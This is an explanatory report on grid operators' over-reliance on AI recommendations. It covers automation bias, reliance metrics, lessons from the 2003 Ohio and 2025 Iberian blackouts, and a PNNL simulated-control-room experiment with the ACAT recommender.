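# Over-reliance on AI recommendations by power grid operators: effects on autonomy, skill and accountability

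## How grid operators work and what over-reliance means

A grid operator, or system operator, is the person in a control room who keeps an electricity network within its limits in real time. Operators work in shifts, day and night, for the company that runs the network. In Europe, companies that run high-voltage networks, such as TenneT in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany, are called transmission system operators (TSOs). Operators have long used computer models of the grid. Network companies have recently begun to give them artificial intelligence (AI) tools that forecast supply and demand, sort alarms and, in a few places, recommend what to do about an overloaded line.

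AI recommendations are sometimes wrong. Over-reliance means following or depending on a recommendation when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. This can lead to bad individual decisions, and operators who stop checking recommendations may also lose the skill to check them. They may then still have the authority to decide but be unable to use it, which also makes it harder to say who should answer for an error. There is little direct evidence from grid control rooms. Much of the research comes from pilots, doctors, drivers and paid participants in online experiments, and applying it to the grid depends on argument.

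### An operator's shift

Operators watch flows, voltage and frequency. Flow is the power that each line and transformer carries. Too much of it heats the equipment. A hot line sags and may touch a tree, and protective relays disconnect equipment that exceeds its rating. Voltage has to stay within a band, because high voltage ruins insulation and low voltage can be an early sign of collapse. Frequency (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) shows whether generation matches demand, and it falls when demand exceeds generation. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, collected remarks that operators from four utilities made during simulated shifts at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory. The operators noted, for example, that frequency had settled at 60.2 hertz, and that they did not like their 230-kilovolt equipment to go above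 241 kilovolts. They also moved quickly from describing the grid to saying what they would do.

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), also from PNNL, gives the fullest account of operators' work. Even a small or mid-sized network company receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. People take most control actions, either by switching equipment remotely or by telephoning field crews and other control rooms.

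A grid with n elements must keep working if any one of them fails, a basic rule that engineers write as n−1. Contingency analysis tests this repeatedly. The software removes one line, transformer or generator from a model of the present grid, calculates the resulting flows and voltages, then restores that element and removes the next. US standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, and most companies run one every five minutes. A single run for the western North American grid may cover more than 9,000 contingencies.

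Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each carrying 700 megawatts with a limit of 1,000. Neither is overloaded, but if one fails, its 700 megawatts shift to the other, which then carries 1,400, or 140% of its limit. Relays would disconnect that line too, and the power would shift to whatever other routes existed. The operator is therefore breaking the rule even while both lines are working. To comply, the operator must limit the two lines to 1,000 megawatts in total, 500 each, and find another path or source for the remaining 400 before either line fails.

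Anderson and colleagues describe an operator doing this sum on a training system. The operator sees two lines at about 70%, adds the figures in their head and expects an overload of roughly 40%. The contingency analysis gives 34.8%. The difference is plausible in a meshed network, where some of the power can take other routes. The operator forms an expectation before using the software to test it.

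Most grid operators in the United States come from line crews, substations or naval reactors, and few have an engineering degree. They tend to make decisions the way the psychologist Gary Klein found that firefighters do. They recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones, think of one action that might work, play it through mentally, and consider another only if the first fails. Grid operators supplement this mental run-through with simulation software, because even experienced people find it hard to estimate the size of an effect when the grid is in an unusual state.

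A remedial action is a step that removes or prevents an overload or voltage problem. Operators try the free ones first, such as switching a line or a capacitor (a device that raises voltage), or changing a generator's voltage setting. In the example, suppose a third identical line is out of service and the operator can switch it back in. The 1,400 megawatts then spread over three lines, and the loss of any one leaves 700 on each of the other two, which is safe. If no free action works, the operator pays some generators to produce more and others less. The last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off customers' power. Where a violation could spread across a region, the operator usually has 15 minutes to correct it. After a violent storm brought down dozens of lines in Ohio in June 2022, operators shed 500 megawatts based on a software calculation of what further failures would do.

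The calculation has known weaknesses even without AI. It assumes that the grid moves smoothly from its state before a failure to its state after, and it generally leaves out the additional equipment that would trip in a cascade. When a case fails to solve, the operator usually calls an engineer to find out whether the model is wrong or the grid is really close to collapse, so checking a computer's output is already part of the job.

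### Where AI enters

Forecasting is the most established use of AI. ERCOT, the company that manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, has machine-learning tools that predict how much energy the state's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, starting two hours ahead in five-minute steps. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists text assistants built on language models only as a possibility, but the tasks it suggests for them are serious and include recommending load shedding in an emergency. PNNL and Amazon Web Services have agreed to use the laboratory's simulated control room to test AI tools for fast-moving disruptions, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*.

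Alarm sorting addresses a problem that operators themselves complain about. Fallon found that managing alarms was difficult in the simulated shifts, and harder when people rotated between stations. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a study by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, includes alarm management among five selected uses, along with renewable forecasting and congestion management (keeping flows below their limits). The summary also includes a warning about over-reliance, but it is based on experience in financial markets.

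A recommender is software that proposes actions to an operator, who decides whether to carry them out. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports that TenneT's GridOptions, which proposes remedial actions for the coming 24 hours, is one of the first AI-based recommenders in a transmission system operator's control room. Machine learning has made less progress in contingency analysis. The grid's layout changes constantly, which makes it hard to assemble valid training data. In 2024, Anderson and colleagues judged that few machine-learning tools for this task, if any, were in use in control rooms.

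All of these tools give advice, whereas automatic control acts without waiting for anyone. For example, automatic generation control continuously adjusts power stations to keep supply and demand in balance, and relays disconnect faulty equipment in a fraction of a second. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) describes the usual trade-off. A system that carries out its own recommendations saves work when it is reliable, but one that only recommends gives people a chance to catch its errors. People may not take that chance, and if an operator accepts every recommendation, the arrangement works much like automatic control with a short delay. A forecast can also influence a decision without recommending anything, because an operator who sees no congestion on tomorrow's chart has no reason to prepare for it.

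### Reliance, automation bias and autonomy

Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting or ignoring correct advice that would have improved the decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, because a person may distrust an adviser and still follow it when they have no better option.

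They also explain why it matters that the person could have found the error. If a tool's mistakes are random and leave no trace, nobody can tell its good advice from its bad, and the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the tool. Judging case by case helps only when the mistakes have a pattern that a person can recognise, such as a recommender doing badly whenever a particular substation is under maintenance. An operator who follows bad advice they could not have detected has had bad luck, and calling it over-reliance would wrongly blame the operator.

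Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by opening a line on a tool's recommendation although another display shows that the voltage nearby is already low. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine raised no alert. Alberdi et al. (2009) give the example of an experienced radar operator who misses a target because the computer did not highlight it, though they would have spotted it unaided. Errors of omission are harder to guard against in a control room because the screen shows no recommendation to question.

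A person is out of the loop when they supervise automation and no longer know the system well enough to take over. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) traces this to the design of recommenders in general. The software gathers and interprets the information, and the human comes in only at the end, as a safety check, often without having looked at the situation before judging the answer. The grid operator who added 70 and 70 had looked at the situation, but with a recommender, the same operator might see a proposed solution before examining the problem.

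Operator autonomy is the practical ability to form an independent judgement and act on it, as distinct from the formal right to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly treats autonomy as dependent on competence, since people need to understand and deliberate to make their own choices. Even if the rules give operators the final say on every action, they may lack the time, information or practice to disagree with an AI recommendation.

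### How over-reliance grows

Over-reliance most naturally begins with a run of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues retell the story of Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016 and wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while busy with emails and calls. This is one anecdote about a driver, but the statistics behind it apply to any adviser. A tool that is wrong one time in twenty, at random, will still give twenty correct answers in a row more than a third of the time. An operator who starts using the tool during such a run will overestimate its reliability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which early experiences with a system strongly shaped later behaviour.

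Good performance in ordinary conditions is also weak evidence of how an AI system will perform in an emergency. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that a system could make erratic decisions in a disaster that is poorly represented in its training data. This is a hypothetical risk rather than a reported incident. If the warning is right, operators would come to trust the system during normal operation and then rely on that trust in a disaster.

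Time pressure leaves operators less room to check recommendations. Koster and colleagues asked operators to think aloud as they worked during two sessions in TenneT's control room, and found that decisions depended heavily on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. A day ahead, operators have time to explore options but the weather is uncertain, while close to real time the problem is clear but they have little time to act. The sessions did not measure over-reliance. Working close to real time could raise or lower the risk of it, because advice given then rests on better data and may deserve more confidence, but operators have less chance to test it.

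Checking also takes effort, which people try to limit. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. The task was labelling data, which is very different from running a grid. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, add that people over-rely less when the benefit of being right clearly justifies the effort. Grid operators have strong reasons to be right, but on most days most recommendations concern routine matters, where another check seems to gain nothing.

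Confirming recommendations can eventually become a habit. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), which proposes software to take over cases from overloaded security staff, acknowledges that the software could train them to approve without scrutiny, and that complacency gets worse when people handle several tasks at once. To counter this, it proposes sending a sample of cases back for mandatory human review. The paper bases this concern on earlier research on automation and does not test it on operators.

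When a recommender is new, grid operators may well rely on it too little before they rely on it too much. Anderson and colleagues describe US operators as sceptical of new technology and insistent on extreme reliability, and expect them to leave unused any tool that does not fit the way they decide. Operators who do so could miss out on better performance. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare, notes that most studies found better overall performance with decision support, even though it introduced new errors. But initial scepticism does not protect operators from over-reliance once the tool is familiar, because the mechanisms above affect people who have already accepted the software and seen it do well.

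### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with a tool does not settle whether they over-rely on it. They may have reached the same answer by themselves. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask each person for a judgement before showing the advice, and for a final decision afterwards. They then look only at cases where exactly one of the two, person or tool, was right at the start, and calculate two fractions:

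- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept to their own answer.

Suppose an operator's first decision is wrong in 20 cases where the AI's advice is correct, and the operator switches to the advice in 12 of them. In 10 other cases, the first decision is right and the advice is wrong, and the operator keeps the first decision in 7. The two scores are 12/20, or 0.6, and 7/10, or 0.7. A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both. An operator who always follows the advice would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one who always ignores it would score the reverse, so judging how well an operator uses advice requires both scores.

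Results vary greatly with the setting. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI adviser. Without explanations, they switched to correct advice in about 30% of the relevant cases and resisted wrong advice in about 72%, so under-reliance was the larger problem. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They gave 57 people with some background in AI 20 security alerts from drones, and the AI's verdict was wrong on six of them. Resistance to wrong advice was 0.57 when participants saw only the verdict, 0.29 when a dashboard explained it and 0.11 when they could question a chat interface. Overall accuracy still rose, from 0.62 to 0.74 with the dashboard and 0.71 with the chat, because the AI was right on the other 14 alerts and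 agreeing with it was usually correct. A network company that tracked only average accuracy would have judged both interfaces a success and missed the fall in resistance to wrong advice.

The two fractions leave out cases where person and tool make the same mistake, which older measures count as over-reliance and which could matter greatly on a grid where both work from the same faulty data. They also require a record of the person's judgement before seeing the tool's answer. A control room whose recommender shows its answer straight away has no such record, so neither fraction can be calculated from its logs. The participants in these studies are also usually novices, as they were in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

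### An illustration: 1,000 recommendations

This example uses invented numbers to show how the amount of checking affects the outcome. A recommender issues 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who checks a wrong recommendation finds the error 80% of the time. The operator checks a random selection of the recommendations and follows the rest.

| Share checked | Wrong ones checked | Errors caught | Errors let through |
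|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Half | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| One fifth | 10 | 8 | 42 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |

An operator who checks everything lets 10 errors through, and one who checks a fifth lets 42 through. The number of errors let through is 50 × (1 − share checked × 0.8). If a check takes three minutes, the operator who checks a fifth saves 40 hours over the whole series but lets 32 more errors through. The temptation to check less is easy to understand, because in both cases the operator finds no error in 24 out of every 25 checks.

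Operators can catch more errors by choosing well which recommendations to check. If an operator knew which grid conditions the tool handles badly, and the fifth they checked therefore contained half of the wrong recommendations, 30 errors would get through instead of 42. Someone out of the loop lacks this kind of knowledge. An error that gets through does not always cause harm, since the next contingency analysis may expose it within minutes or a colleague may object.

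The 80% is probably too high. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment that did not involve grid operators, people overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. At a rate of 40%, an operator who looked at all 50 wrong recommendations would still accept 30 of them. Trained operators may do better, at least while they have time to look, because they know their grid far better than experimental participants usually know their task.

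## The 2003 blackout: operators who trusted silent alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout that began in northern Ohio cut power to an estimated 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. AI played no part, but operators at the power company FirstEnergy depended on alarm software that had stopped working without alerting them, and for over an hour they discounted calls from people who had seen signs of trouble on the company's lines. The main source is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), which draws on call transcripts, logs, interviews and simulations. It provides direct evidence from grid control rooms, but it covers a single afternoon, and the investigators were looking for the causes of the blackout and did not measure how much operators relied on the software.

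FirstEnergy ran the network that supplied Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran a neighbouring one. Each had a reliability coordinator, an organisation that watches over several companies' networks. FirstEnergy's was MISO and AEP's was PJM.

### 12:15 to 15:05: the tools fail

MISO was the first to lose its overview of the grid. Its contingency analysis depended on a state estimator, software that calculates voltages and flows across the network by fitting live measurements to a model of the grid. At about 12:15 the result contained an unacceptable error because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic five-minute runs, corrected the model, got good results by 13:07 and went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on. Staff noticed this at about 14:40, but the software then failed again because the model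 did not show that another line had tripped (disconnected automatically) at 14:02. When an engineer named that line as the likely cause at 15:09, a MISO operator wrongly replied that it was in service. Twenty minutes later, the operator called PJM to check. The software did not return to normal operation until 16:04.

By mid-afternoon, MISO's staff at least knew that the state estimator was not working. They may have felt little urgency, because MISO still considered the tool to be under development.

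At FirstEnergy, a 597-megawatt generating unit tripped at 13:31, so the Cleveland area had to import more power. Nobody consulted the contingency analysis then or later that afternoon, although the software was probably running. It had caused problems since 1995, and staff had come to run it only when they had doubts about the grid. This looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance. A check at 13:31 would probably have found nothing wrong, since the investigators' simulations show that the grid met the n−1 rule until 15:05. After that, a check could have been valuable.

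FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. It normally sounded a tone and marked the screen when a line tripped or a voltage went outside its limits, but the system had no function to warn operators that the alarms had failed. The main server crashed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54, and each crash automatically paged the company's computer staff. They restarted the main server by 15:08, saw that every process was running and believed they had solved the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

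The operators had some clues that their alarms had failed. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on several paper charts drew flat lines. Alarms had also failed before. One operator's log has an entry for the loss of alarms at 14:14, although the operator may have written it later. The investigators found no sign that this operator told colleagues at the time.

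### 15:05 to 16:13: the lines fail

At 15:05 the Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. The grid then violated the n−1 rule, because losing the Hanna–Juniper line as well would have pushed a third line past its emergency limit. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this, but its operators did not know the line was out. MISO's computers showed that some circuit breakers had opened, but its operators would have had to look up which line the breakers belonged to, and they did not identify it until that evening.

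Hanna–Juniper hit a tree at 15:32, at 88% of its rating. Star–South Canton, which had touched a tree and reconnected earlier in the afternoon, went out for good at 15:41. Meanwhile, other people were calling FirstEnergy's control room. The Task Force reconstructed these exchanges, among others:

| Time | Caller | What the caller reported | Response at FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | AEP | Star–South Canton had tripped and reconnected at 14:27 | Operators had seen nothing; they discussed it at 14:51 and let it drop |
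| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the substation confirmed the trip | No alarms, so no problem |
| 15:35 | Power plants and another control centre | Voltage spikes and other disturbances | Something was wrong, but probably on someone else's system |
| 15:45 | AEP | Star–South Canton was out and other lines were overloaded | Operators recognised that the line's breakers were open |
| 15:56 | PJM | Sammis–Star, another major line, was above its emergency limit | Operators could not confirm it and thought AEP had lost equipment |

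The 15:19 call comes closest to over-reliance as defined earlier. The operator took the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing had happened, even though a substation record showed that something had. Checking the line's breakers would not have settled the matter, because the line had reconnected. But a confirmed trip without an alarm was a reason to suspect the alarms. The rest of the system was still collecting valid data, so the operators could have found the error by searching the displays and seeing that Harding–Chamberlin was out, though the search would have been slow.

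Callers were sometimes wrong, too. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported a fault they had seen but named the wrong line. The operator looked up that line and saw power flowing normally. PJM's warning at 15:56 may have been hard to confirm because the companies used different emergency limits for the Sammis–Star line. FirstEnergy's was 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a measure of electrical load), while PJM, MISO and AEP used 1,076, so a flow between the two limits was an overload by their standard but not by FirstEnergy's.

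At 15:42 one of FirstEnergy's operators told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." Three minutes later the shift supervisor warned a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. They did not declare an emergency or shed load. Smaller lines were already failing under the extra power, and at 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line tripped. This set off a cascade, with each failure overloading or destabilising other equipment too fast for people to intervene. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down.

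### Software, people and trees

The alarm failure explains why FirstEnergy's operators missed the first three line trips, but overgrown trees caused the trips. All three lines were within their emergency ratings at the time. If the company had kept the trees short, the lines would probably have stayed in service and the alarm failure might have done no harm. FirstEnergy cleared trees on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry. A consultants' study for the investigation concluded that the common practice was inadequate.

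Poor communication delayed the discovery. The computer staff knew about the servers and the operators knew about the calls, but neither group told the other until 15:42. Operators also rarely passed on what callers had told them. They sat in separate rooms, kept separate handwritten logs and had no wall map to make a missing line obvious.

FirstEnergy's operators were also poorly trained. They had learned on the job, had never been through a major disturbance and had no simulator training. By about 15:45 they knew the grid was in trouble, 20 minutes before the Sammis–Star line tripped. In the investigators' simulations, shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the wider blackout. It would have been "a local Ohio problem", Allison Silverstein, an adviser at the federal energy regulator, told reporters (Los Angeles Times, *Ohio Utility Faulted in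 Blackout*). Working alarms could have given the operators an hour to shed that load. In 20 minutes, even a well-trained crew might have struggled, because FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and had to send people out to disconnect the rest.

The Task Force made 46 recommendations, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*. Investigators had found seven violations of the industry's reliability standards, but those standards were voluntary, lacked detailed rules on testing critical monitoring software, and had no rules on trees near lines. In the official press release, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*, the Task Force called for mandatory standards with penalties and for FirstEnergy's shortcomings to be corrected. The United States now has mandatory standards with penalties. The Task Force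 also wanted better training and certification for operators, as ACHR News (2004) reported.

### How far the case applies to AI advice

FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission, missing problems because no alarm sounded. The case is therefore most relevant to AI tools that sort alarms or forecast congestion, since operators may assume that no warning means no problem. It offers little evidence about errors of commission, such as opening the wrong line because an AI tool recommended it.

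The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. A simple monitoring program can tell operators that alarm software has stopped, but it cannot detect bad advice from a recommender that is running normally. MISO's software for monitoring groups of important lines had a problem closer to bad advice. It kept producing results after 15:05, but it still assumed that Harding–Chamberlin was in service and so predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper failed. The investigators do not describe anyone at MISO weighing that result against other evidence, so it does not prove over-reliance.

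AEP and PJM came nearer to an error of commission. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to prepare to cut power trades by 350 megawatts to relieve Star–South Canton. The line tripped before they could make the cuts, which would have achieved little anyway because most of its power was serving local customers. Their earlier contingency analysis had not covered enough of FirstEnergy's lines to predict the overload. But the operators chose the remedy without any software recommending it.

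### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In the 2025 blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal, operators recognised a problem and acted on it. The blackout left more than 50 million people without power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, convened 49 experts to investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, describes the event as the first European blackout due to excessive voltage. Its summary of the causes does not include a failed alarm or a wrong recommendation.

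Red Eléctrica, the Spanish TSO, gives its own account of the preceding half hour in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). At 12:03, power and voltage began to oscillate across the grid. The control room cut exports to France by 800 megawatts and connected more lines, which steadied the grid. The oscillations had also lowered the voltage, so operators disconnected shunt reactors, which lower voltage when connected. When another large oscillation began at 12:19, they cut exports again, this time to Portugal as well.

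These steps stopped the oscillations but also pushed voltage up. Lines that carry less power tend to raise voltage, and many of the solar plants that reduced their output also absorbed less reactive power, the part of the power flow that mainly affects voltage. From 12:22, operators reconnected reactors by hand. They also asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start.

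At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use, and manual switching was too slow to add the rest. Generators in Granada producing 355 megawatts tripped at 12:32:57. Nineteen seconds later Badajoz lost another 727 megawatts, and within a second several provinces lost 928 megawatts. Each loss raised the voltage further and led more generators to disconnect. Red Eléctrica puts the blackout at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the loss in Granada.

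Red Eléctrica (2025) maintains that the reactors worked correctly and could not make up for power stations that failed to regulate voltage as the rules required. ENTSO-E's panel also found that conventional power stations had not controlled voltage effectively, but it counts the slow manual switching of the reactors among the causes. The panel's wider list of causes deserves more weight because Red Eléctrica has an interest in the answer, while experts from companies that the blackout did not affect led the panel.

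### What better advice could have changed

In Spain, the Andalusian plant could have been running by 12:30 only if someone had requested it by 11:00, an hour before the first large oscillation, so any advice to start it would have had to come by then. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations to 10:30, so a forecasting tool might have had some early signs to use, but Red Eléctrica says that even at noon nothing pointed to what followed. Between 12:22 and 12:32, a recommender might have predicted how far the export cuts would raise the voltage and suggested which reactors to reconnect first. pv magazine reported that operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators supplied. No one knows whether either tool would have prevented the blackout. Once the generators in Granada had tripped, an operator would hardly have had time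 to read a recommendation, let alone check it, and only automatic equipment could have responded.

Ohio's operators had much more time. A contingency analysis run just after 15:05 with correct data would have shown the danger 26 minutes before the second line failed and an hour before the cascade. FirstEnergy had the software, but its operators did not look at it, and the investigators could not determine whether its data were up to date.

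Both cases count against the idea that operators would be safer without decision aids. From 14:14 to 15:42, FirstEnergy's operators were in effect working without alarms, and this did not improve their grasp of the grid. The Task Force considered it humanly impossible to watch and understand everything on a power system at once, which is why alarms exist. If a network company rejected a recommender because operators might trust it too much, it would avoid some errors of commission but lose the warnings and options that the tool gets right. A fair comparison would set operators with an imperfect tool against the same operators without it, in the time they actually have.

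FirstEnergy's operators were worse off than operators who know their alarms aren't working. If they had known, they could have checked the displays by hand, asked neighbouring control rooms what they were seeing and taken AEP's first call seriously. A company can prepare for this by switching off the alarms without warning during a simulator exercise and timing how long the operators take to notice.

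## An experiment with an AI recommender in a simulated control room

Neither blackout involved an AI recommender, so neither shows how a grid operator treats AI advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at PNNL that recorded how one power-system expert worked with and without a prototype recommender called ACAT (AI-Based Contingency Action Tool). He distrusted the tool and often ignored it. The researchers did not plant wrong recommendations, so the evidence on how often people follow bad advice comes from other fields, including medicine and the military.

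### How ACAT produces a recommendation

ACAT proposes remedial actions for problems that contingency analysis has found. Its developers simulated one grid many times with different amounts of load and generation. They ran contingency analysis on each case to find the violations and rate their severity. They then used the results to train a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples.

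When a new problem arises, a separate search algorithm compares the grid's current load and generation with states known to be stable. It works step by step towards a list of actions that would free the grid of violations. The neural network then checks whether those actions would cause new violations, and a large monitor displays the list as text.

For example, the two parallel lines described earlier carried 1,400 megawatts but could safely carry only 1,000. In a stable state, generators on the receiving side might supply the other 400. ACAT could then recommend lowering output on the sending side by 400 megawatts and raising it by the same amount on the receiving side.

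ACAT was an early prototype, at level 3 on a nine-level scale of technological readiness. Its developers had trained it on a single grid with a fixed layout, so even excellent results would not have shown that it was ready for a control room.

### One expert and seven scenarios

The experiment took place in PNNL's simulated control room over three partial days. Few operators were available during the COVID pandemic, so the team used only one participant. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience with real-time control rooms. He had never used ACAT, the test grid or its operations manual, and the first day included training on them.

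The grid was a standard model with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. The researchers wrote three easy scenarios, three medium ones and one hard one, and the participant faced each both with and without ACAT. In one easy scenario, the loss of a line raised voltages at a time of low demand. In the hard one, the contingency analysis software could not find a solution, so he had only the manual and, in one of the two trials, ACAT to guide him. Each time, he could test a remedy in a study copy of the simulation before carrying it out on a second console that stood in for the real grid.

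The researchers timed him and calculated two penalties. The action penalty measures how much he changed the grid, since moving generation costs money and switching equipment can damage it. The system penalty measures how far the grid was still outside its limits when he finished. He also wore a harness that recorded his heartbeat, because the intervals between beats vary less when mental workload is high. After each trial he rated his workload and his trust in ACAT, or in the written procedures if he had worked without it.

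### Speed and quality

The table gives completion times in seconds and action penalties on the main console. The figures without ACAT are from his first attempt.

| Scenario | Time without ACAT | Time with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Overloads after losing a line (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
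| Overload after losing a transformer (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after losing a line (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse after losing a transformer (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Contingency analysis fails to solve (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The zero in the first row comes from a trial in which he entered a solution from memory. In the other six scenarios he averaged 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it. Wenskovitch and colleagues found that the tool had no statistically significant effect on completion time (p = 0.69). If ACAT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as theirs about 69% of the time. With so few trials, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

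Practice makes the comparison harder to interpret. When he repeated three of the scenarios without ACAT, he took 150 to 194 seconds, far less than on his first attempts. In three of the four scenarios where he was slower with ACAT, he had used the tool first, so he may have been faster without it simply because he had already seen the problem.

In two scenarios, the participant was slower on his second attempt, so practice cannot explain the difference. He solved the transformer overload in 468 seconds without ACAT, then took 918 seconds with it. He solved the voltage collapse after a transformer loss in 148 seconds with ACAT, then took 289 seconds without it.

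The slow trial produced the better remedy. He ran extra checks on ACAT's recommendation and ended up changing the grid about half as much as before. In the fast trial he left part of the problem unsolved, and the system penalty was 79, compared with 46 without ACAT. He had found and tested a complete remedy in the study copy, but on the main console he skipped one step, switching a reactor, because he was overconfident in his own judgement that he did not need it.

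### Workload and trust

His heartbeat suggested a higher workload with ACAT in three scenarios, and some of the heart measures did in a fourth. It suggested a lower workload in one scenario, and the results were mixed in another. His own ratings differed little between the two conditions. The largest difference was in the transformer overload, where he rated the work as harder with ACAT although his heartbeat suggested it was easier. Data from one person are not enough to tell which measure was right.

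Participants in another control-room experiment, reported in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), also tended to see an AI system as extra work. Those who followed its recommendations more closely rated its help more highly. This is only a correlation, and it does not show whether people follow advice because they already find it helpful or come to find it helpful because they follow it.

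In five of the seven scenarios, the PNNL participant trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every aspect the researchers asked about. His average ratings in those scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 out of 5 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. In the first trial, he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and clarity about as highly as the procedures', but his ratings of ACAT dropped quickly.

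He explained why in the interviews. Interpreting ACAT's recommendations took him longer than solving the problem without them. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name. It recommended load shedding too often, although he solved every scenario without shedding load, and it never proposed switching a line or starting an idle power plant. The fixed layout of the training cases may explain why ACAT left out line switching. He also felt he had not used ACAT long enough to know how reliable it was.

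Wenskovitch and colleagues call the operator's behaviour disuse, meaning he rejected what the tool could do. Some of it may have been under-reliance, but an operator who refuses to cut off customers unnecessarily is using good judgement. Clearer explanations would not have fixed the tool's recommendations to do so, and the researchers conclude that making a tool more transparent may not be enough to earn trust if its recommendations are poor.

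### What one participant can and cannot show

One participant is enough to reveal some faults, such as having to translate the bus numbers, which any operator used to substation names would face. The researchers could report this to ACAT's developers without recruiting anyone else. But they would need more participants to learn how common a reaction is, or whether ACAT helps or slows operators in general.

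The participant also differed from most US grid operators, few of whom have an engineering degree. In their 2024 account of operators' work, Anderson and colleagues report that operators are more willing than engineers to treat customers' load as a tool for protecting the wider grid. A working operator might therefore have objected less to ACAT's load shedding, although operators also regard load shedding as a last resort. The participant also had no colleagues to consult, whereas a real operator could ask the shift supervisor or call a neighbouring control room.

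The experiment did not measure over-reliance. The researchers did not record the operator's answer before showing him ACAT's, so nobody can calculate the two reliance fractions from their results. They compared trials with ACAT available to trials without it. Because the operator often disregarded the tool, the comparison provides little evidence about what happens when an operator follows it.

### Later work with grid staff

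The team planned a larger study with several engineers. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) then reported experiments with operations engineering staff on the same 118-bus grid, with the same type of recommender. Participants reduced the total system penalty in 85% of scenarios. The researchers also compared how much people and the AI adjusted the grid, for example by changing generators' output. A person with the recommender made adjustments no larger than those of a person without it in 57% of scenarios, and smaller than those of the AI alone in 83%.

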